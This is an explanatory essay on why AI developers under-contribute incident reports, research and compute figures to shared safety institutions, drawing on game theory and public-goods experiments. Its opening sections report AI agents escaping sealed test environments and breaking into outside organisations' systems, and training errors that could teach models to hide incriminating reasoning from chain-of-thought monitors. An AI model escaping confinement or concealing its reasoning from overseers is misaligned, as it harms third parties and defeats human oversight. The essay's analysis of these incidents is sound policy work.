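# Collective-action problems in sustaining shared AI safety institutions

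## What shared AI safety institutions are and what firms contribute to them

A shared AI safety institution is a body, agreement or legal channel that collects safety information from several AI developers for the benefit of more than one of them, or of the public. Examples include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and the channel through which developers report serious incidents to the state of California. A firm joins such an institution once and in public, but the institution then depends on its members continuing to contribute incident reports, research results and figures. Each contribution burdens the firm that makes it, much of the benefit goes to others, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm has given what it could. This is a collective-action problem because the group would do better if every member contributed, yet each member does better by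 leaving the contributions to the rest.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, escaped from an environment in which OpenAI had meant to confine it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face wrote about the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to a running chronology by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

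Because of what had happened at OpenAI, its rival Anthropic then searched its own records for models that had got online from test environments that should have been sealed, according to PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, from three incidents, in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The earliest incident dated from April. OpenAI later published its own findings and a list of new safeguards, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, so competitors could adopt the same safeguards as well as learn about the risk.

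The warning was more useful than usual because the developers shared a supplier. Irregular, an outside company that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If any of the four had noticed the trouble in spring and told the others, the others could have checked their own arrangements with Irregular months earlier.

Disclosure, however, led to criticism and an investigation. Insurance Journal (2026) reported criticism that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have been monitoring its agents. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own admission that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

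When Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, it decided instead that the incidents did not require public disclosure (*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, The Irish Times, 2026). Its reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google may have made this decision in good faith, but for those seven weeks outsiders could not tell whether a developer that reported nothing had no incidents or had decided not to disclose them.

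### Three kinds of contribution

Developers contribute incident reports, safety research and threat information, and figures on compute (the computing power used to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). These contributions differ in how much they burden the developer, who benefits from them, and how likely a missing one is to be detected.

Filing an incident report takes staff time, embarrasses the firm and sometimes exposes it to legal risk, while the benefits spread to rivals with the same flaw, people whom the next incident would have hurt, and legislators. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on the benefit to legislators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks on which later policy can build. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* likewise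 describes disclosure as infrastructure for future rules.

Outsiders are more likely to notice that a firm has failed to report a break-in than a training mistake, because break-ins leave traces in other people's systems. In September 2026 three outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May, and the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorised activity by such agents on its own sites once it looked. Training mistakes leave no such traces. Using a new automated tool, OpenAI discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally graded models on their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model graded on it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI reported the error in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading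 CoT during RL* and said it had found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the affected models. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the error otherwise. Anthropic had already disclosed a similar error, which affected about 8% of the chains of thought in one model's training. The nonprofit Redwood Research responded with a post entitled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

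Safety research and threat information cover what a developer learns about weaknesses and dangers before anything has gone wrong. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information on flaws in models (such as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards), on attempts to steal or manipulate models, and on capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The contributor spends researchers' time and gives up some advantage, since a description of a weakness may also show a competitor how the model works. The other members benefit directly, but they can't see what a firm has withheld. The Forum's progress report *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the shared material, but it gives no count by firm, so outsiders can't use it to judge how much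 each member contributed.

Developers can easily compile a compute figure because they already track their computing for their own budgets. The drawback for a developer is that disclosing the figure reveals something about the size of its next model and the money behind it. Regulators gain most from disclosure, since both California and the European Union use training compute in deciding which models their rules cover. A missing figure is easy to spot because it leaves a blank on the form. Checking a reported figure is harder, because the data centre operator sees only part of the computing and only the developer knows which work belonged to which model.

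### Sharing with peers and reporting to an authority

Firms make these contributions through two kinds of channel, which people in the field often treat as one. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing, usually two-way exchange. Members share findings before an incident happens, and only as long as they trust one another. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government body after an event that meets a set definition. A law or order usually compels it, although a firm can also report voluntarily.

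The options for dealing with a firm that shares nothing depend on whether firms send information to each other or to an authority. Peers can stop sending material to the firm, but an authority cannot withhold the benefits in this way. If regulators use a report to warn the industry, or legislators use it to write a better rule, everyone is protected equally, including developers that kept quiet about their own incidents. The authority can only persuade such a developer to report or penalize it, and to impose a penalty it must first find out that an incident took place.

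The Forum also warns against mixing the channels. If taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report, it argues, companies will "rationally limit what they share". It would therefore leave near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, largely to voluntary sharing, and keep mandatory reports for incidents above a clear threshold. The Forum represents companies that would have to file those reports, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but the incentive it describes is real. The brief does not address one drawback of its proposal, which is that only members learn from a near miss shared through an industry exchange. A threshold based on harm would leave out events like Google's three break-ins, which the company says were harmless.

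### Public goods, club goods and the prisoner's dilemma

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the provider can exclude people who do not pay. A public good, such as street lighting, does not run out as people use it, and people can benefit from it without paying. A club good, such as a subscription library, does not run out either, but its provider can exclude people who do not pay. Free riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing.

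Two firms tempted to free ride face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both contribute than if neither does. Suppose that a contribution leaves the firm that makes it 2 units worse off and the other firm 3 units better off. The units are arbitrary. Each cell gives firm A's result, then firm B's.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
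|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

In a simple example with two firms, A and B, contributing costs a firm 2 units and gives the other firm 3. If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 2 by contributing and gets 0 by withholding. A does better by withholding in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had contributed. Adding firms increases the lost benefit but doesn't change the incentive to withhold. In a group of six, a contribution that costs 2 gives the other five firms 3 each, or 15 in total, but the contributor still gets none of that benefit.

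If the firms run a club that passes material only to those that contribute, a firm that withholds while the other contributes gets 0 instead of 3. This removes the gain from free riding, so if A expects B to contribute, A does better to contribute too, getting 1 instead of 0. If A expects B to withhold, it has as much reason to withhold as before. The result also depends on the club recognising withholding, which is easy when a member sends nothing but hard when it sends a little.

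The table leaves out anything a firm gains from its own disclosures. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public by the time OpenAI spoke on 21 July, so OpenAI probably had less to gain from silence than it would have had a week earlier. A firm that expects the story to come out anyway, or that wants customers and regulators to think of it as careful, has a net loss from disclosure of less than 2. If disclosure leaves the firm better off overall, the dilemma disappears. The dilemma is most severe for failures that a developer can expect to keep to itself, such as the training errors.

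Of the things firms contribute, incident reports are the closest to a public good. The custodian, the organisation that receives reports and decides who sees them, can keep the reports confidential, but it cannot limit the benefits of safer practice or better law to the firms that reported. Reports do use up the custodian's attention, however, and the Forum points out that overly broad definitions of an incident would bury serious cases under trivial ones.

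Threat information that circulates only among the Forum's members is a club good. Some of it has to stay within the club, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Safety research becomes a public good when a developer publishes it, and rivals can use it whether or not they publish anything themselves. The Forum plans to try sharing threat information with frontier developers outside its membership. This would widen the club, but it would also weaken the reason to contribute unless the newcomers share information in return.

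Compute figures fall in between, depending on who receives them. When a regulator uses a figure to decide which models need scrutiny, the public benefits, whoever supplied it. Developers could in principle share figures only among themselves, as a club, but competitors would use them mainly as commercial intelligence, so each firm has reason to want the others' figures and keep its own secret.

### The institutions in late 2026

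The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary information exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI under a March 2025 agreement and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that require incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Advisers to California's governor have since proposed wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European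 Commission's AI Office. The OECD's monitor catalogues incidents already reported in the press, so it needs no reports from developers but misses any incidents they keep quiet.

Two other arrangements only partly fit the definition. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are more duties within each company than contributions to a common pool. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its planned work includes rules for reporting incidents, and the three founders would bear the burden of writing rules that could benefit others, which theorists call a second-order free-rider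 problem. In the Chinese-language account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

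## Why founding an institution and contributing to it are different problems

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launch their planned standards body by early 2027, they will have agreed on an institution, which is hard for three rivals. They will then have to give it incident reports and other material every year, some of which each company would sometimes rather keep private. A group can succeed at founding an institution and still fail to contribute to it, because the burdens of the two tasks come at different times and outsiders can usually see only the founding.

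### From the signature to the first serious incident

Rivals, regulators and journalists can read an institution's list of members, and they will ask why a firm is missing from it. A firm that joins gets praise and a say in the rules immediately, while most of the burden comes later. Joining can therefore be worthwhile even for a firm that has thought little about what it will report.

The firm decides again after every incident whether to contribute, usually in private. A harmless glitch may take an afternoon to write up, whereas a break-in at another company brings lawyers, journalists and perhaps a state investigation. Reporting is therefore hardest for a member when the incident is most serious.

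A firm can sign a reporting agreement sincerely and still withhold a report later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm expects ten reportable incidents over the life of the agreement. It would lose 1 unit from reporting each of nine incidents and 30 from reporting the tenth, a serious one. If every member reports everything, the firm expects to gain 50 from the others' reports. Full reporting by everyone is therefore worth 11 to the firm when it signs (50 minus 39), so it signs intending to comply. When the serious incident happens, the firm avoids losing 30 by staying silent, and it keeps receiving the other members' reports as long as nobody finds out. It has then filed nine of its ten reports and looks like a good member, but it has withheld the one that the others probably needed most.

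Membership is therefore weak evidence of contribution. Google DeepMind was a party to the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement throughout the weeks when Google kept its three break-ins from the public. Google may have told the other members privately, but outsiders had no way to know whether it had.

### Supplying rules, keeping promises and watching each other

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied how farmers, herders and fishers manage shared resources, such as irrigation canals and mountain pastures, without an outside power to force them. She identified three problems that groups must solve to govern themselves: the supply of rules, credible commitment and mutual monitoring.

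Somebody has to create an institution's rules, and good rules benefit everyone who lives under them, including people who did no work on them. The political scientist Robert Bates, whom Ostrom quotes, concluded that a group could fail to get an institution even if every member would gain equally from it, since each would wait for the others to build it. The founders of the planned standards body also face this second-order free-rider problem, in which each party is tempted to let others do the work of creating or enforcing the rules that stop free riding.

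Keeping a commitment is harder than making one because circumstances change after the promise. Ostrom's example is an irrigator who agrees to take water only in turn. Agreeing is easy in a normal season, and it encourages the neighbours to agree too. In a drought, taking water out of turn may save the whole crop. Complying is worthwhile only if C > B − S, where C is what the irrigator gets by complying at that moment, B is the gain from breaking the rule, and S is the penalty, which counts only if somebody notices the violation. A drought sharply raises B, though the promise stays the same. A serious incident similarly raises an AI developer's gain from breaking its commitments.

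Somebody has to monitor the members, but monitoring takes effort and its benefits are spread across the group. Ostrom cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who asked why a self-interested worker would ostracise colleagues who refuse to join the union. Ostracising them is unpleasant for the worker, while the gain is shared by everyone. Paying the worker to do it doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then fund the payment.

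These problems compound one another. Without monitoring, promises are not credible, and without credible promises nobody has much reason to propose rules. Ostrom wrote her book because self-governing institutions exist, even though this reasoning implies that they hardly should. She thought theorists had been too pessimistic about people's ability to change their situations. Still, she expected groups whose members act independently to put too little effort into building a shared system, "and particularly" into maintaining it, because of free riding.

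Overuse in her cases is easier to notice than a missing contribution to an AI safety institution. Water runs out as people take it, so a farmer at the tail of a canal has a reason to look upstream when the flow drops. When an AI developer withholds a report, the other members receive no sign that anything is missing.

### Bargaining over an agreement and enforcing it

Ostrom's reasoning doesn't explain why firms found shared AI institutions at all if they can foresee that members will hold back. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) offers a possible answer. Fearon argued that nearly every attempt by states to cooperate involves two problems in sequence. The states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then they have to enforce the one they chose.

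In his model two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. While they argue, each bears the cost of having no agreement. Once one side gives way, they enter a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely, in which either can cheat and gain until the other notices. If one is ever caught, both stop cooperating for good. A party whose share of the deal is worth z per year will keep its word if

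rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here a is a party's yearly gain from cheating while the other complies, c is its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, Δ is the time it takes to detect cheating, and r is the discount rate, which is higher the less a party cares about the future. The condition has to hold for both parties, so if both would suffer equally from having no agreement, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one.

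AI institutions look weakest on detection time. A firm might gain 0.5 a year from mutual reporting, lose 0.5 a year if reporting collapses, and discount the future by 10% a year. If secrecy is worth 10 a year to that firm, the condition holds only if the other members would discover it within about a year. If secrecy is worth 20, they would have to discover it within about six months. A training error that leaves no trace outside the company could stay hidden for far longer.

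Enforcement gets easier as the parties care more about the future, because they have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. But Fearon finds that bargaining takes longer. A party that expects to live with an agreement for decades has more to gain from favourable terms and less to lose from another month of waiting, so it holds out longer. In his example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait to two years.

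The result depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction if the parties can offer any compromise. He also calls his evidence preliminary, though some of it is suggestive. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community missed repeated deadlines while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Both expected the agreement to bind them, which gave them reason to fight over its terms.

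If the parties do not expect an agreement to be enforceable, they have little reason to bargain seriously. In Fearon's model, a state may as well accept the other side's terms, since it has no intention of keeping to them. He expected such parties to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. He found this pattern in arms control. In the 1950s, when neither superpower could easily check on the other, American officials used the talks largely to win over public opinion. The two sides reached a serious agreement in 1963 on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance. They agreed to limits on missile systems once they could count them by satellite.

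This gives firms a reason to found institutions they do not expect to contribute to. Founding one publicly has value in itself, and a vague commitment requires little of them. A voluntary exchange that publishes no measure of what each member contributes could be such an institution. A more generous reading is that its members are starting with what they can manage and learning how to do more. The launch would look the same under either reading, so an outsider cannot tell from the launch alone which is right.

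AI development may also make founding easier and contributing harder. A firm that expects the technology and its competitors to look quite different in three years has less reason to hold out for perfect terms, but also less reason to protect its standing with the other members when a burdensome report is due. Fearon's model has both effects, although he did not write about firms.

### The case that institutions are easier to keep than to create

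Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, took nearly the opposite view in *After Hegemony* (1984). He wanted to explain how the trade and monetary arrangements built under American leadership after the Second World War could survive a decline in American dominance. He argued that regimes, the rules and organisations through which states cooperate in some area, are easier to maintain than to create.

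Part of the argument is that regimes are hard to replace. Negotiating one takes years and sometimes needs a dominant power to push it through, and members that let it collapse would have to repeat that effort to replace it. Governments may therefore keep a regime that suits them imperfectly, even if they would not bother to build it today.

A working institution also gives its members regular meetings, shared definitions and a record of past conduct, so they can tell more easily whether others are complying and can punish those who are not. Fearon, who disagreed with this school about bargaining, similarly summarised it as arguing that institutions can make dealings more regular and help members monitor each other, and so support cooperation that depends on retaliation.

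The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Before they can share the first report through a new channel, lawyers have to negotiate confidentiality terms, engineers have to build secure storage, and everyone has to agree on definitions. The fiftieth report requires none of this work, and staff who have exchanged warnings for two years already know whom to call. If set-up was the main obstacle, contributions should rise over time.

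There is also evidence that such institutions can last. Ostrom studied how water users in southern California created rules for sharing underground basins. Years later, her student William Blomquist checked whether the arrangements still worked. He found the institutions operating well and the basins in much better condition. Scholars of treaties have likewise found that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement plays little part in this.

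George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Fearon cites, argued that high compliance with treaties may mean that the promises were easy to keep, because states promise only as much as they expect to be able to enforce. An AI institution whose members all meet their obligations could likewise require very little of them.

Keohane's claim and the worry about contributions can both be true, because an institution can survive even when its members contribute little. Members that would never pay to build a reporting body again may keep it open, attend its meetings and report only their least embarrassing incidents. Sunk costs protect the body from closure, but they don't make it less damaging for a member to disclose a particular break-in. They therefore help with contributions only where the main obstacle was the expense of setting up the reporting channel.

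Keohane's point about information depends on where the information comes from. Exporters notice when a foreign government raises a tariff, whatever that government tells the trade organisation. An incident-reporting body learns about a member's failures mostly from that member. If the member withholds a report, the body lacks the information the other members would need to catch it. Keohane is therefore probably right about contributions whose absence others would notice, such as compute figures and reports of attacks on outside companies, but probably wrong about training errors and internal near misses, unless auditors or whistleblowers reveal them.

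### An experiment in founding

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people will found an institution that binds them when they could free ride on one founded by others. They put students at the University of Amsterdam into groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every member of the group 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. An individual player therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, while the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

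Each round had three stages. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would commit its members to full contribution. The willing players then learned how many others were willing and voted on whether to form it. The organisation formed only if all of them agreed, and its members shared a cost of 2 points. Finally, everyone outside the organisation decided freely how much to contribute.

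With a return of 0.4, three members who contribute everything earn about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A fourth player who stays out and contributes nothing earns 44. If that player joins, each of the four earns 31.5. Three is the smallest organisation whose members come out ahead, since two would earn only 15 each. With a return of 0.65, the smallest is two. The standard prediction is that self-interested players will form an organisation of exactly the minimum size and the rest will free-ride. In a larger organisation, any one member could leave and still benefit from the others' contributions, but at the minimum size, a single departure would make the organisation collapse.

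| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted size of organisation | 3 | 2 |
| Rounds in which someone was willing to join | 220 of 220 | 216 of 220 |
| Organisations formed | 95 | 132 |
| Organisations that included all four players | 79 (83%) | 90 (68%) |
| Formed when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Formed when three were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Formed when two were willing | 3% | 38% |
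| Formed when one was willing | 0% | 28% |

Players founded organisations in 43% of the rounds in which someone was willing to join when the return was lower, and in 61% when it was higher. These were mostly not of the predicted size, because players wanted everyone to join. When three players were willing and the return was 0.4, they rejected the organisation more than three-quarters of the time, although each would have earned more with it than if nobody contributed. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this largely to fairness, since people dislike binding themselves while someone else profits from staying free. The chance to organise still more than doubled average contributions with the lower return, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. With the higher return, the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant.

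Refusing to form a smaller organisation could also put pressure on a player who dropped out to return. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) describe four groups that had been forming full organisations when one player dropped out. The other three players rejected the smaller organisation and cut their contributions. In three of the groups, the player came back and the full organisation formed again in the next round. In the fourth, the player had dropped out in the last round, so nobody could respond in a later round.

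The players never faced the problem of contributing after they had joined. In the theoretical model, an organisation automatically punishes any member that gives less than everything, severely enough that none would hold back. In the main experiment, the rules committed each member's full 20 points. The published article added a version with 52 more participants, in which members could choose how much to give but were punished if they held back. It produced no significant differences except slower learning. The design therefore tests founding but not later contribution, since no player had to detect members that withheld or decide whether to punish them.

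The timing also differs from a real institution's. Each organisation lasted one round, so the players had to found it up to 20 times and could see each time who was willing. A developer signs once, and others cannot see what it contributes afterwards.

Both versions of the paper report 95 and 132 organisations and the same rates of formation for each number of willing players. With the higher return, the share formed is 60% in the working paper and 61% in the article, apparently because the first is a share of all 220 rounds and the second is a share of the 216 in which someone was willing. The article's larger addition was a theory of how a dislike of unequal outcomes could lead to organisations that include everyone.

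In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt compared a rule that required everyone to take part with rules that let a smaller group go ahead. The weaker rules did not increase the number of institutions, and the researchers concluded that unanimity worked best. AI developers, by contrast, formed the Frontier Model Forum without some of their rivals. Large companies may tolerate free riders better than the students in the experiment did, or the Forum's members may have promised so little that they saw no reason to resent companies that stayed out.

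### When players must keep paying for the institution

*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues) came closer to the problem of repeated contribution. In the experiment, 125 students in Kiel played in groups of five. In each round, players who took part chose whether to contribute to a common pool and whether to pay a tax for an authority that punished non-contributors. One taxpayer was enough to establish the authority for the whole group, so each player had a reason to leave the tax to someone else.

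In some rounds the authority punished only players who failed to contribute to the pool, and in others it also punished tax evaders. Punishing evaders raised the share of players who contributed from 61.4% to 96.5%, and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 a round. The institution worked noticeably worse when it depended on voluntary funding, even though the players had experience of the game.

Hilbe and colleagues also let groups choose between the two kinds of authority. When a majority vote bound the group for the next 15 rounds, 12 of 15 groups chose the authority that punished evaders. When each player could choose individually every round, only 2 of 10 groups had at least half their members in favour of it at the start, and 18% of players paid the tax over the first five rounds. That share rose to 56% in the last five rounds as people learned, but the groups with a binding vote still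 earned more overall.

So a founding decision can secure later contributions if it binds the members and if the penalty covers failure to support the institution itself. The result also partly supports Keohane's side. The researchers point out that setting up an authority may take a lot of resources, but that extending it to pursue evaders as well takes relatively few. They add, however, that tax evaders are easy to spot because the tax is due in advance. An AI institution could police unpaid membership fees in the same way, but unreported incidents would be harder to police because it does not know how many reports are due.

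### Filling a pool and leaving it alone

Many people in such experiments are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they see others doing so. Only a minority always contribute or always free ride. When an institution is founded, the list of signatories shows every member that the others have joined. If members later cannot see what the others contribute, those who would have matched a generous partner may assume that others are giving little and hold back. Outsiders then cannot distinguish them from members who never intended to contribute.

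Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, measured how conditional cooperation depends on whether the shared good already exists. In their provision game, each of four players began with 20 tokens and could put them into an empty pool. In their maintenance game, the pool began with 80 tokens and each player could withdraw up to 20. In both games, a token in the pool was worth 0.4 money units to every player and a token a player held was worth 1 to that player alone, so the incentives were identical. Everyone earned 32 if all the tokens ended up in the pool and 20 if none did.

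Players left fewer tokens in a full pool than they put into an empty one. Research on status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are, suggests they would do the opposite. In groups that stayed together for 27 rounds, the pool averaged 10.6 tokens in the maintenance game, where it started full, and 16.9 in the provision game, where it started empty. The gap was there from the first round, when players left 27.7 tokens in the full pool and put 41.3 into the empty one.

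The researchers had also asked players beforehand what they would do for each possible average contribution by the others. In the provision game, 64% were conditional cooperators, compared with 42% in the maintenance game. Players who would give nothing, whatever the others did, made up 17% in the provision game and 28% in the maintenance game. One explanation is that people see putting something into a pool as generous and reciprocate, but easily overlook it when someone leaves something in.

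The gap closed when players could punish each other by giving up 1 unit to take 3 from the target. The average pool rose to 43.1 tokens in the maintenance game and 44.1 in the provision game. Players punished low contributors more harshly in the maintenance game, which seems to have made up for their being less willing to match each other voluntarily.

"Maintenance" here means not taking tokens out of a full pool, so this only appears to contradict Keohane. An incident-reporting system is more like the provision game, because it starts each year empty and needs new reports. The comparison is therefore only partly relevant to founding and contributing. It is most relevant to duties of restraint, such as the duty not to use a rival's confidential account of a weakness for commercial advantage.

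The provision game on its own is closer to the problem of an institution that needs constant supply, and its results are discouraging. The groups began by filling about half the pool but averaged about a fifth of it over the 27 rounds. In the Amsterdam experiment, a control group with no chance to organise played almost the same game, with four players, 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Its average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. People often start generously and give less as they learn how little the others give. In both experiments, contributions held up better once there was some way to bind or punish players.

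Gächter and colleagues acknowledged that earlier comparisons of giving and taking had produced mixed results. They simulated 1,000 further experiments by repeatedly sampling their own participants' stated attitudes and beliefs, and contributions were lower in maintenance than in provision in 70% of them. A single experiment could therefore easily find no difference, or the reverse.

A larger experiment by Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Its 3,653 participants played a single round in groups of four. They gave more in provision than in maintenance, by about 4 to 7 percentage points of what they could have given, compared with about 11 points in the single-round version of the 2017 experiment. In the second of the paper's two studies, the gap was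 7.2 points among people who had to answer within five seconds and 1.3 points among people who had to wait at least ten. The first study, which had a looser time limit, found no such pattern. A company that spends weeks with its lawyers before deciding whether to report an incident is unlikely to decide on impulse, so the gap between provision and maintenance may matter less for AI developers than it did for students.

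## Why a member may share little: a model of two firms

The students in these experiments kept tokens because a token was worth more to them in hand than in the pool. A firm in a safety institution can hold back for a less obvious reason. If it shares information, other members may do less safety work of their own, and the firm would then have less to learn from them.

The model comes from economic research on computer security. From 1998 the US government encouraged industries to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, whose members exchange reports of security breaches and ways to prevent them. In *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches* (2002), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn asked separately why a firm would join a center and why it would then reveal its breaches fully. Their 2003 paper, *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*,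 modelled two firms that had already joined.

### Spending, sharing and expected cost

Each firm in the model protects one set of data, such as its customer records. Four quantities describe it, shown here for firm 1:

- x₁ is what firm 1 spends on security.
- θ₁ is the share of its security information that it passes to firm 2, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- L₁ is what firm 1 loses if an attacker breaks in.
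- P₁ is the probability of a break-in at firm 1. It falls when firm 1 spends more, and also when firm 2 spends more and shares what it learns.

Firm 1 chooses its spending to make its expected cost as low as possible:

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

The product θ₂x₂ is the part of firm 2's spending that also protects firm 1. If firm 2 spends 8 and shares a quarter of what it learns, firm 1 gets 2 units of protection without spending anything. Sharing has no direct cost in the model. It takes no staff time, and customers never hear about the breach. Gordon and colleagues therefore left out most of the reasons AI developers had for staying silent in the summer of 2026, but still found that firms have a reason to withhold information.

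In the simplest version, a unit of protection from the partner works exactly as well as a unit of the firm's own spending. Call x₁* the amount firm 1 would spend without help, which is the point where one more dollar of spending saves only a dollar of expected losses. When θ₂x₂ arrives free, firm 1 cuts its own spending by the same amount, to x₁* − θ₂x₂. Firm 2 does likewise, and solving the two equations together gives

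x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

with the same formula, numbers swapped, for firm 2. It holds as long as neither firm could get all the protection it wants from the other.

### What a firm gains by withholding

Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own. Each cell of the table gives firm 1's spending and then firm 2's. Each firm is equally secure in every cell, so it is better off spending less.

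| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 shares half** | 6.67, 6.67 | 10, 5 |
| **Firm 1 shares nothing** | 5, 10 | 10, 10 |

If both firms share half of what they learn, each spends 6.67 and receives 3.33 from the other, which adds up to the 10 it wanted. If firm 1 then stops sharing, firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. Firm 2 still shares half, so firm 1 receives 5 and needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 saves 1.67 because its refusal to share made firm 2 spend more. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, each spends 10 again.

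Gordon and colleagues extended this to a wider class of cases in which firms choose how much to share, learn each other's choice and then set their budgets. A firm's expected cost rises with the amount it shares. They concluded that the only equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing only its own choice, is for both to share nothing.

That uniqueness claim is slightly too strong. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 spends 10 whether it shares or not, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Firm 1's information lets firm 2 spend less, but firm 1 was getting nothing from that spending. So it is also an equilibrium for firm 1 to share half while firm 2 shares nothing, because firm 1 gains nothing by stopping and firm 2 would spend 6.67 instead of 5 if it started to share. The proof assumes that the partner is sharing something, so it establishes only that no equilibrium has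 both firms sharing. If sharing takes even a little staff time, a firm whose partner shares nothing will stop sharing too, and the uniqueness claim becomes correct.

The order of events matters more, because firm 1 gains by withholding information only if firm 2 notices that it is receiving less and raises its budget in response. If firm 2 fixed its budget beforehand, firm 1 would neither gain nor lose by sharing. An AI developer therefore gives the other members no such reason to withhold information if its safety budget does not depend on what it receives through an exchange.

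### When sharing makes firms less safe

In the example, when both firms share, their total spending falls from 20 to 13.3 because they no longer duplicate each other's work, but the risk doesn't change. This is only because of how the simple version links spending to safety. Gordon and colleagues gave two other formulas with different results.

With one formula, a firm that stands to lose 100 spends 9 without information from its partner and has a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 3 units, it spends 4 and its risk falls to 5%. With the other formula, a firm with the same potential loss spends 1.70 without information from its partner and has a 0.185% chance of a breach. If it receives information worth 1 unit, it cuts its spending to 1.56 and its risk rises to 0.194%.

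The firm stops spending when the next unit would reduce its expected loss by only one unit. In the formula where the risk rises, each unit of spending removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the unit before. If the firm has cut back, the next unit removes a smaller proportion, so the firm stops with more risk left over.

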